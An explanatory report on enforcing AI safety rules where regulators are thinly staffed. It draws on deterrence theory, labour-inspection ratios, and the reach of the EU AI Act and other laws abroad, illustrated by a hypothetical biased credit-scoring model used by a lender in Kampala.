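# How AI safety rules work where enforcement institutions are thin

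## How rules are enforced, and how AI differs from a factory

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and official guidance that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from harming people. Wealthy jurisdictions have written most of them, but many of the systems they concern are also used in countries with few inspectors, large informal economies and AI regulators that are new or have no staff. Enforcement is thin when a state has rules but lacks the staff, powers, data or courts to detect and punish most breaches. The problem is much older than AI, and most of what researchers know about it comes from studies of factories, farms and forests.

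A hypothetical digital lender in Kampala, Uganda, pays a foreign company for a model that turns applicants' phone and mobile-money records into credit scores, which it uses to decide who gets a loan. The model gives lower scores to people who share a phone with relatives, so the lender refuses many women who would have repaid. Uganda has had a data protection law since 2019. Under its 2024 guidelines, digital lenders must get explicit consent before sharing customer information and may not mine a borrower's contact list to recover debts. But regulators don't have enough capacity to audit, investigate and sanction violations, according to *Uganda's Digital Economy* (2026), a brief from CIPESA, a digital policy group based in Kampala. Officials are therefore unlikely to test the scoring model, and the refused applicants have no way of knowing that it treated them unfairly.

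### From written rule to changed conduct

Several steps lie between a written rule and changed conduct. Somebody must owe a duty, and somebody must detect a possible breach. An authority must then make a finding and impose a sanction, the state must collect any penalty, and the injured person should obtain a remedy. *Effective enforcement of labour standards*, a background paper from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, similarly describes enforcement as running from prevention to remedy and includes courts, unions and complaint bodies as much as inspectors.

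The duty often already exists for AI in lending. In Kenya, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner lists credit scoring among high-risk applications in its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and interprets the country's data protection act as requiring an impact assessment before any high-risk processing begins. But such a duty can exist without anyone being able to check compliance. The ILO paper proposes an "enforceability test" for new rules at the drafting stage, to check whether the rule is clear, whether anyone can verify compliance in practice, and whether the authorities have the powers and resources to do so.

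Detection is harder. The same Kenyan office has to regulate more than a million enterprises that hold personal data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. It can visit only a small fraction of them, so it must rely on complaints. Complaints work when the victim can see the wrong, as in the case that led to Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data protection act, in July 2025. The director of a digital lending company had circulated a WhatsApp video he or she had made with a borrower's photograph, name and contact details, and had threatened to expose the borrower on TikTok. The borrower complained to the regulator, according to LEX Africa's *Uganda's First Data Protection Conviction* (2025). An applicant rejected because of a faulty score has no such evidence to bring.

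A regulator may find a violation without punishing it. After a complaint in 2020, Uganda's national IT authority investigated SafeBoda, a ride-hailing company with over a million users, and found that it had shared personal data with an outside analytics service without specific, informed consent. The authority imposed no penalty but gave the company two weeks to submit an action plan and four months to fix the problems. CIPESA sees this as a sign of a wider preference for correction over punishment.

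Regulators may never collect the fines they impose. Brazil's federal environmental agency, IBAMA, issued about 8,000 fines a year between 2010 and 2016, worth more than 4 billion reais annually, but payments never exceeded 4 percent of that yearly total, according to Mongabay's *Rectifying the damage* (2025). Most offenders go to court, where delay reduces the value of the fine and may cancel it. A fine lapses if the agency takes more than five years to identify and notify the offender, leaves the case idle for more than three years, or fails to collect within five years of the final decision. Wealthy states have a milder version of the same problem. Britain's data protection regulator has collected 26 percent of the value of the fines it has imposed since 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Collects Just 26% of Value of Fines Since 2020*.

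Victims are the last to benefit from enforcement, if they benefit at all. The Brazilian research institute Imazon examined more than 3,500 lawsuits that federal prosecutors had brought over illegal deforestation in the Amazon. Agência Brasil's *Deforestation in Amazon* (2025) reports that only 5 percent led to compensation.

### The deterrence condition

The standard theory of why firms obey treats each of these steps as a probability. Ronconi and Raphael (2024), in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World*, trace it to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled an offence as a choice: the offender weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. If that probability is split into its steps, a firm complies when

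*cost of complying < chance of inspection × chance of detection × chance of collection × fine.*

The chance of inspection, or inspection coverage, is the share of workplaces or AI deployments that an official checks in a year. The chance of detection is the chance that an official who does check notices the breach. The chance of collection is the chance that officials then impose a fine and collect the money.

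The numbers below are invented. Suppose it costs the Kampala lender $10,000 a year to test its scoring model and have a person review refusals.

| Situation | Inspection | Detection | Collection | Fine | Expected penalty | Does the lender comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed regulator | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | $500,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Few inspectors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | $500,000 | $2,000 | No |
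| Few inspectors, tenfold fine | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | $5,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes, on paper |
| Few inspectors, tenfold fine, almost no collection | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | $5,000,000 | $250 | No |

In theory, a legislature can make up for a shortage of inspectors by raising the fine, but this does not work when fines go uncollected. If only 1 in 100 fines is collected, the fine would have to exceed $200 million before the lender had reason to comply, far more than a small lender could pay. If no fines are collected, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine is.

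Larger fines have further drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A firm that faces a ruinous penalty has more reason to spend on lawyers or to close and reopen under another name. It also has more reason to pay a bribe, and Schrank (2014) points out in *Improving Labor Inspections Systems* that a bigger sanction is a greater temptation for judges and inspectors. Ronconi and Raphael report that, in research on ordinary crime, the likelihood and speed of punishment appear to deter offenders, while the evidence on severity is mixed. They suspect that employers respond to severity more than burglars do, because a firm has a commercial interest in learning the odds. Bad publicity can add to the penalty, but it adds little where most competitors break the same rule.

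### Ignorance and lack of skill

The condition assumes that the firm knows the rule, knows it is in breach and could comply if it chose to. A rival body of research doubts all three assumptions. Robert Kagan and John Scholz, whose 1984 work Schrank builds on, called firms that break the law whenever doing so is profitable "amoral calculators", and warned that an enforcement strategy built on any single theory of non-compliance is likely to backfire. In Schrank's approach, the reason for a breach is diagnosed before a remedy is chosen. A threat works on an amoral calculator, but it may drive an ignorant or inefficient firm underground or out of business. Training helps an ignorant firm, but a calculator will accept the advice and keep breaking the rule.

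Some of the evidence for the rival view is direct. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied plants in Minnesota that had to report their toxic emissions in 1991. Signs that a plant was unlikely to know of the duty explained violations better than signs of evasion did, and violators tended to be small facilities with small releases. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that awareness of the rules was critical to whether Danish farmers obeyed them, and that coercion by inspectors could backfire. Enforcement is not thin in Minnesota or Denmark, but Chile comes closer. It allows small firms to take training instead of paying a fine for a first offence, and an early evaluation that Schrank cites found slightly higher compliance among firms that trained than among those that paid. However, firms already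 inclined to comply may have been more likely to choose training.

A randomised trial in Peru supports the deterrence side. In late 2017 the national labour inspectorate ran the trial on 1,045 firms with at least 50 employees and a high risk of hiring off the books. A third of the firms received a letter setting out the fines, a third received a letter about the benefits of formal employment, and a third received no letter (Bosch and Cruces, 2024, *Large Firms and the Intensive Margin of Labor Informality*). A year later, the firms that had received letters had enrolled 9.8 percent more workers in social security on average, according to *Chasing Informality*, an Inter-American Development Bank account of the trial. Only the letters about fines had a significant effect, and only in very large firms. Over two years the gains rose and fell with the tourist season, which led Bosch and Cruces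 to conclude that these firms had been hiring seasonal staff informally to evade tax. They found no fall in employment at the firms.

The Peruvian and Danish results are compatible. A firm with hundreds of employees already has someone who understands social security, so a letter about the benefits of formality tells it nothing new. The studies suggest that threats suit large, capable firms and advice suits small ones. Many users of AI are likely to resemble the small firms. Uganda's data protection office says that only 10 percent of the people who handle personal information have specialised training (allAfrica, *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage As Digital Transformation Accelerates*, 2025). The Kampala lender may not know that its model penalises shared handsets, and a fine would not show it how to check.

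Advice cannot fully replace sanctions. *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) examines a strategy in which the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only against those who resist. The strategy appeals to poor states because persuasion is cheap, but it still needs an expensive "big stick" as a last resort.

### Developers, deployers and where the model runs

The Kampala score involves two companies, a developer and a deployer. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer, here the lender, uses it on people. A lender that retrains a purchased model on its own loan book might be both, because Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. "Provider" means the developer in EU law, but in the Kenyan guidance it means whoever makes a system available to others.

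Where the model runs also matters. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. The lender sends an applicant's data over the internet and gets a score back, so the developer can log each request, limit what customers do and close an account. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, including the numerical weights it learned in training, and run it on their own machines. The developer can then neither see how it is used nor stop that use. Such models appeal to poorer countries because of their price. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, names the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as affordable options for these countries, and the makers of both have released versions for download.

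### What carries over from factories

The same reasoning about enforcement steps should apply to AI as to factories. A fine can go unpaid for an unlawful credit score just as it can for a locked fire door, and an official without a vehicle or a computer detects few breaches of either kind. AI differs from factories mostly in who can see a breach and who has the power to stop it.

AI deployments are harder for inspectors to find than factories because there are more of them and a bank can start one without putting up a building. Inspection coverage is already low for workplaces in most poor countries, and it will be lower still for software. However, a hundred lenders may rent the same model, and a fault in it then appears at all of them. One competent test of the model at the supplier could do what a hundred factory visits would do in the garment trade, although each lender's data and cut-off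 scores would still need a local check.

People harmed by AI are also often less able to report a violation than workers are. Ronconi and Raphael observe that a worker usually knows who has wronged her, since she knows her employer, and that this gives private complaints more scope than they have in most property crime. A refused borrower may not know that a model scored her at all. Even if she does, one refusal doesn't prove bias, which shows up only across hundreds of decisions. But software can be easier to inspect. A manager can tidy a factory floor before the inspector arrives, whereas an official who obtains a lender's records and access to its model can run old applications again and compare the results. Doing so takes skills and legal powers that a thinly staffed regulator may not have.

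AI also differs from an export factory in who is harmed and who has leverage. In the factory, the people harmed are the supplier's workers, and the customer is a large foreign brand that can take its orders elsewhere. With AI, the supplier is the large foreign company, the customer is a local bank or clinic, and the people harmed bought nothing from the developer. A small lender that asked a major AI company to submit to an audit would have little to bargain with.

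Because the developer is abroad, a local regulator may struggle to reach it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that countries which mainly use AI can enforce their own rules against local deployers, since this requires no foreign cooperation and law-abiding competitors have a reason to want cheats punished. They also say that such countries must first strengthen their agencies and courts, which countries with thin enforcement cannot do in the short run. They are less hopeful about developers, and think that only a handful of states can enforce their rules abroad. Kenya's experience with lending apps supports this view. Its data commissioner has struggled so much with foreign digital lenders that her office is seeking legal assistance from other governments to shut down the worst of them, according to ITWeb's *Foreign digital lenders give Kenya a conundrum*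 (2025).

But the concentration of AI development in a few companies is also an opportunity with no close parallel in manufacturing. The developer of a hosted model can check its own logs and cut off an abusive customer within minutes, without an inspector or a court. Whether it will depends on its incentives. The logs also record only the request and the score, not whether the lender refused the loan or whether the refusal was lawful in Uganda.

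This power extends only as far as the developer's records. Labour inspection has a similar limit in informal work, which registration, social security and labour law do not reach. Pignatti (2026) found in *Labor-Law compliance in an informal labor market* that when Colombia reformed its inspection system, each additional inspector raised compliance among registered firms but had no effect in the informal sector. AI has two rough counterparts to informal work. One is the downloaded model, which may run on a laptop that neither the developer nor any official knows about. The other is the personal account. A nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone leaves no contract or purchase record at the clinic, and although the developer can see her account, it may not know that she is a nurse. Colombia's result suggests that extra officials would improve the conduct of registered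 banks and hospitals but would not affect the use of downloaded models or personal accounts.

Braithwaite proposes that regulators with little capacity work through networks of outside actors who have more. Three methods apply this idea to companies that operate across borders when the local regulator is weak. Liability at home makes a company answer to its home country's courts or regulator for harm it has caused abroad. In buyer audits, a customer writes a code of conduct for its suppliers and usually pays a private firm to check that they follow it. International standards set requirements that a certifier can check in any country, so a certificate takes the place of an inspection the local regulator doesn't carry out.

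## What AI laws in wealthy jurisdictions say about use abroad

AI laws in wealthy jurisdictions mostly protect their own markets, and their duties begin when a company sells into that market or uses AI there. People elsewhere benefit only indirectly, when a duty improves the model itself or makes a company publish something that anyone can read. If the law of a developer's home country also protected people abroad, those in countries with thin enforcement would have less need of a strong local regulator.

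### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place a system or general-purpose model on the EU market or put a system into service there. It also applies to deployers based in the EU, and to developers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it.

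A firm in Nairobi that runs software to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris falls under the Act because the employer uses the ranking in France. According to the preamble, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act reaches this far to stop companies from evading it by moving abroad and to protect people in the Union.

However, if the developer of the Kampala lender's scoring model is based in Berlin and sells only to African lenders, it has no duties under the Act for that model. "Placing on the market" means first making a system available on the EU market, and putting a system into service counts only if it happens in the EU. A sale to a Ugandan lender is neither, and nothing else in Article 2 covers a developer merely because its office is in the EU. The Act does not cover the refused applicants either, because Article 2 includes affected people only if they are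 located in the EU.

If the Berlin company also sold the system to a German bank, it would have to meet the high-risk duties for that sale, and the Ugandan lender might receive the same improved version. If the lender were established in the EU and scored Ugandan applicants from there, it would be a deployer under the Act on a literal reading, because Article 2 covers deployers based on where they are established, not where their customers live.

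In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed closing part of this gap by extending the Act to EU-based companies that sell banned systems outside the Union (amendment 147 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The final Article 2 has no such provision. The amendment would not have helped the Kampala applicants, because credit scoring is a high-risk use, not a banned one.

Human rights groups had campaigned for an export ban. During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* cited China's use of systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs. After the provisional deal on the Act, Amnesty's *EU* called the outcome "a dangerous double standard". EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, made the same complaint.

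The EU's 2024 regulation on forced labour prohibits companies from exporting products made with forced labour or selling them in the EU, according to Better Regulation's *Article 1 Subject matter, objective and scope* (2024). Legislators could therefore have written a similar export ban into the AI Act, but it would have been harder to apply to most AI systems. Forced labour has already happened when a product leaves the EU, whereas the harm from a scoring model depends on what its buyer does later.

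### When the high-risk duties begin

Even inside the EU, the duties that matter most for credit scoring have not started. An amending regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

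The EU's legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A country that copied the Act with its original dates would have less time to prepare than the EU, one of the world's richest regions, gave itself.

Older systems get a further exemption. A developer that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. A credit-scoring product that reaches the EU market in 2027 could therefore stay on sale there, and in Kampala, without ever meeting those duties.

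### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

The rules for general-purpose models do more for people abroad. Under Article 53 of the Act, developers that offer such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk.

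A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before selling a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. Foreign developers of high-risk systems will also need a representative once the rules for those systems apply. The requirement gives EU officials someone under the jurisdiction of EU courts. Kenya's data commissioner has no such contact when she pursues foreign lending apps, and the EU representative has no duty to answer her letters.

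These duties also help people outside the EU because they apply to the model itself, and developers usually sell the same model everywhere. If a developer finds and fixes a dangerous capability before a European release, the Kampala lender gets the fixed model too. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level". A model that gives unsafe medical advice only in Luganda, a language spoken mainly in Uganda, might harm many people without creating a risk at that level.

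The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, with some exceptions, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines.

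All of these powers are limited to the EU market. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model in Europe, but the same model could stay on sale in Africa. When a national authority in the EU asks the AI Office to act against a system under its exclusive supervision, the office must state within four months whether it will, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation. The procedure is for authorities in member states, so a Ugandan regulator could write to the AI Office, but the procedure would not oblige the office to answer.

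### California, New York and South Korea

California and New York regulate a much narrower group of companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers large developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

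The published frameworks are the most useful part of these laws for people abroad. A ministry in Nairobi can read what a developer has promised to test before release and ask for the results before signing a contract. Incident reports are less useful because they go to officials in the two states.

SB 53 does not limit its protection to Californians, but its threshold is very high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from biased credit scores is instead spread in small amounts over thousands of decisions. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose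 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in scope. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. It imposes risk-management and assessment duties on "AI business operators", a term that includes developers and deployers, as Schwab and colleagues note. Like the EU law, it protects the domestic market from foreign systems and leaves exports to the law of the buyer's country.

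### The Brussels effect

EU law can still change conduct in places where it does not apply, which is known as the Brussels effect. This happens when companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than two, or when other states copy the law.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, set out the conditions for the corporate form in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The EU must have a market too large for companies to abandon, strict rules, and the capacity to enforce them. The rules must also concern consumers, who, unlike capital, cannot move elsewhere to escape regulation. Finally, making one version for Europe and another for everyone else must be costly. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the law, and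 that large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to follow it worldwide.

Much of the disagreement since then concerns the cost of making two versions. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI differs from data protection in this respect. Companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems to comply with the EU's data protection regulation, and after that they saved nothing by keeping a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and, at almost no cost, prepare less paperwork for some countries. For example, a bank in Frankfurt would get the full risk assessment and instructions, while a lender in Kampala would get a login and a price list.

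Iradukunda (2025) argues the opposite for the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code will in effect follow it worldwide. Christoph also makes an exception for such models, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough, so the two arguments are closer than they appear. Users outside Europe are likely to get models that refuse to help build a biological weapon, but unlikely to get an explanation of how to check a credit score for bias.

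However, the code is weaker than a law. It binds only the companies that sign it, and the amending regulation says it has "limited legal effect". Anton Leicht, another critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that repeated delays and the political difficulty of punishing frontier developers have undermined the AI Act as a whole. The postponement to December 2027 supports his point for credit scoring, because until then companies have no EU high-risk duties that they could also follow abroad.

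Countries can copy a foreign law regardless of what it costs to make two versions of a product, but the law may not suit local conditions. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes that the EU's data protection regulation became a model around the world and that the AI Act is having a similar influence. It also cites critics who warn that poorer countries differ from Europe in social norms, economic conditions and enforcement capacity. The African Union's non-binding 2024 AI strategy groups risks into environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, rather than simply adopting the European categories. Hiring people to inspect high-risk uses takes years, much longer than copying a list of those uses into law.

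### What other countries have enacted

The most detailed evidence on copying comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped AI rules in twenty "middle powers". They define these as jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models but influence how others use or regulate such models. The group ranges from the EU, Japan and Britain to Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing.

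The paper identifies 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has binding rules in all four areas, and no other jurisdiction legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Under the rest, the organisation that wrote the assessment can keep it in its own files, where a regulator with few inspectors is unlikely to find it.

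Counting the topics that a country's AI instruments cover can be misleading. Kenya's and Japan's instruments cover all four areas, but none of them are binding law. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has no instruments in any of the areas.

The researchers built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, which leaves out many ordinary rules on credit, privacy and discrimination that could apply to the Kampala lender. And they recorded what the instruments require, not whether anyone obeys them. Counts of inspectors and regulators' staff are better evidence of compliance.

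In the poorer countries that have drafted AI laws, most of the strictest duties are still in bills. Brazil's main AI bill, introduced in 2023, would put mandatory duties on developers, but it had not become law by 30 July 2026. Brazil does have narrower binding rules, including one on the courts' own use of AI and another on people who distribute synthetic material in election campaigns.

Kenya's 2026 AI bill and Nigeria's 2025 digital economy bill would also impose duties on developers, but neither had passed by the same date. An earlier Kenyan bill, the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, would have created a professional society and a licensing system, but critics said it lacked effective means of enforcement, as Okolo and Raji report. In Nigeria, four earlier AI bills were consolidated and passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024.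 One of them required risk assessments but didn't divide systems into levels of risk as the EU does, so it gave officials no guide to which systems to check first.

Peru and Vietnam have gone further. Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and issued detailed regulations under it in 2025. For Peru, the mapping lists only provisions on prohibitions, and none on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Vietnam, which the mapping does not cover, passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk. The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

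### Testing a copied rule

Before voting on a borrowed rule, a legislature can use the ILO's enforceability test to check whether officials could enforce it. The test covers whether the rule is clear, whether compliance can be verified, whether officials have adequate powers and resources, whether digital tools support compliance or merely add reporting, and whether sanctions are fair but strong enough to deter. The ILO designed the test for labour law, but it works equally well for rules on human oversight of credit scoring.

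The EU AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between the developer and the deployer. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its output and override it, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The table compares a hypothetical Ugandan clause that copies only the deployer's duty with a more specific clause.

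| Part of the test | Copied clause: "assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority" | Specific clause: "a named employee must review every contested refusal within five working days" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | No. A lender cannot tell how much oversight is enough. | Yes. The lender knows who must do what, and by when. |
| Verifiable compliance | Hardly. An inspector finds a job title and a training certificate. | Yes, if the lender must log each review, its date and its outcome. |
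| Powers and resources | Weak. Officials must visit each lender and understand its model. | Better. One official can check many lenders' logs from a desk, if the law lets the regulator demand them. |
| Useful digital tools | No. The lender writes an extra annual report. | Yes. The loan software creates the log as staff work. |
| Proportionate sanctions | Doubtful. A large fine for a vague offence invites a long court case. | Better. A small fixed fine for missing logs, then suspension of the lender's licence. |

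The wording matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the Kampala lender refuses 1,200 applications a day and employs two reviewers who each work eight hours. If they review every refusal, they have 48 seconds for each. The lender would satisfy the copied clause, because it has assigned trained people with the authority to overrule the model, but in 48 seconds they could do little more than click "confirm". If they review only contested refusals, and 5 percent are contested, they have 60 cases a day and 16 minutes for each, which is enough time to telephone the applicant and look at a bank statement.

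The specific clause needs support from other rules. Applicants will not contest a refusal unless the lender has to tell them that software scored them and how to object. A dishonest lender could fake its log entries, so an official should call a few applicants each month to check that the reviews took place. A reviewer can correct a score only if the software shows what lowered it, which depends on the foreign developer. If that developer sells only outside the EU, the AI Act does not require it to build this feature, so the lender would have to ask for it in the contract.

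Even a clause that passes all five parts of the test could leave the original harm in place. A reviewer who reads one file at a time may never notice that the model marks down women who share a phone with relatives. A rule requiring the lender to compare refusal rates between groups of applicants each year and send the figures to the regulator would be just as easy to verify and more likely to expose the fault.

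## Counts of labour inspectors and indices of AI regulators

Even a rule that can be checked from a desk needs an official to check it. The best figures on how many officials countries have come from labour law, because governments that ratify the ILO's 1947 convention on labour inspection must publish annual reports on their inspectors, the workplaces they cover and the visits they make. Researchers who compare AI regulators have mostly had to count laws, strategies and offices instead of officials.

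### The ILO's benchmarks

The 1947 convention requires a "sufficient number" of inspectors but gives no figure. The ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) explained that there was no official definition of a sufficient number because countries give their inspectors different priorities. However, the ILO treated four ratios of inspectors to workers as reasonable when advising governments.

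| Type of economy | Workers per inspector | Inspectors per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial market | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Industrialising | 15,000 | 0.67 |
| Transition | 20,000 | 0.50 |
| Less developed | 40,000 | 0.25 |

The benchmarks were easiest for the poorest countries, where an inspector could be responsible for four times as many workers as in a rich country, even though small, scattered workplaces take longer to visit. They therefore seem to reflect what governments could afford more than what workers needed. Many countries still missed them. The ILO reported that labour administrations in most English-speaking African countries received no more than 1 percent of the national budget, and in some cases 0.1 percent.

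### Converting the ratios

Brazil had 0.66 labour inspectors per 10,000 formal workers in 2011 and 0.52 in 2016, according to *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026). Over those five years the inspectorate shrank by more than a fifth, to about 2,400 people. The paper gives 2016 figures of 0.8 for South Africa and 0.2 for Mexico.

Dividing 10,000 by each ratio gives the number of workers per inspector. For Brazil in 2016, 10,000 ÷ 0.52 is about 19,200.

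| Country and year | Inspectors per 10,000 workers | Workers per inspector | Strictest ILO benchmark met |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2016 | 0.8 | 12,500 | Industrialising |
| Brazil, 2011 | 0.66 | 15,200 | Transition (just short of industrialising) |
| Brazil, 2016 | 0.52 | 19,200 | Transition |
| Mexico, 2016 | 0.2 | 50,000 | None |

On these figures, Brazil has more than twice as many inspectors per worker as Mexico. But the Brazilian ratio covers only formal workers, those with a registered employment contract. The South African and Mexican figures come from the ILO, which divides by all employed people in its published series, so they probably include informal workers.

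A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

1. If 2,400 inspectors make 0.52 per 10,000 formal workers, Brazil had about 46 million formal workers in 2016.
2. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 51.2 percent of workers were informal in 2025, almost the same share as ten years earlier, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). If Brazil matched the region, its 46 million formal workers were 48.8 percent of the total, which was then about 95 million.
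3. Spread over 95 million workers, 2,400 inspectors make 0.25 per 10,000, or one for every 39,000 or so.

Brazil thus drops from the transition benchmark to the one for less developed countries, and most of its lead over Mexico disappears. Brazil's rate of informality may differ from the regional rate, but any plausible rate would greatly lower the ratio.

The ratio of inspectors to all workers equals the ratio of inspectors to formal workers multiplied by the formal share of employment. In North America and Europe, where 8.1 percent of workers are informal, the choice of denominator hardly changes the result. In sub-Saharan Africa, where 87.6 percent are informal, a ratio based on formal workers alone is eight times as high as one based on all workers.

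Both denominators are valid. A ratio based on formal workers describes the inspectors' usual workload, while a ratio based on all workers better reflects how much protection the average worker can expect. The ILO also distinguishes informal jobs that no law covers from those where a law applies but the employer ignores it. Inspectors have no authority over the first kind and seldom have a practical chance to use their authority over the second.

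### Low-income countries

The ILO's own series has little data on the poorest countries. *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons*, the version on DBnomics, a database that republishes official statistics, covers 81 countries and territories as of February 2024. Only six are in sub-Saharan Africa: Mauritius, Namibia, Senegal, Seychelles, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Governments that can't staff an inspectorate may also struggle to report on one, so an average from this series would probably overstate how well staffed the world's inspectorates are.

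Uganda has one labour inspector for every 486,421 workers, according to the Economic Policy Research Centre's *The Business Case For Labour Inspection In Uganda* (2026). With 10.2 million people employed in 2023/24, that ratio implies about 21 inspectors. The benchmark of one per 40,000 workers would require 255, or 234 more, which matches the shortfall the centre reports. Even if inspectors were responsible only for formal workers, and Uganda's rate of informal employment matched the region's, each would still have about 60,000 workers to cover.

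The centre also reports that fewer than half of workplaces had received an inspection in the previous two years. Twenty-one people could hardly have visited close to half of Uganda's workplaces, so the figure probably describes the businesses in its case studies of cocoa, coffee and hospitality. Of these, farms received the fewest inspections, and people on farms knew the least about inspections. Many labour officers also lacked basic equipment.

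Somalia has 35 inspectors for 3,158,000 workers, or about one for every 90,000. The US Department of Labor, which assesses other countries' efforts against child labour, recommends 79, so it still uses the old benchmark of one inspector per 40,000 workers. *Enforcement is Key to Ending Global Child Labor* (2023), written by a department official, reports that the number of countries with enough inspectors fell from 36 to 31 in a year. The department's annual report covers 131 countries and territories.

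### How many workplaces inspectors reach

Inspection coverage is more informative than a headcount because it measures what inspectors do. Lira and colleagues report that inspectors in Brazil visited an average of 236,000 establishments a year between 2007 and 2017, about 5 percent of all formal establishments. At that rate, the average establishment would see an inspector once every twenty years. About 40 percent of the establishments visited each year had no earlier recorded contact with labour enforcement.

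In the invented example of the Kampala lender, a well-staffed regulator inspected 1 firm in 10 and a poorly staffed regulator inspected 1 in 100. Brazil's labour inspection rate is 1 in 20. At that rate, with the well-staffed regulator's other numbers unchanged, the lender's expected penalty would be $10,000, the same as the cost of complying. A middle-income country with a professional inspectorate is therefore close to the point where deterrence fails, even without problems collecting fines.

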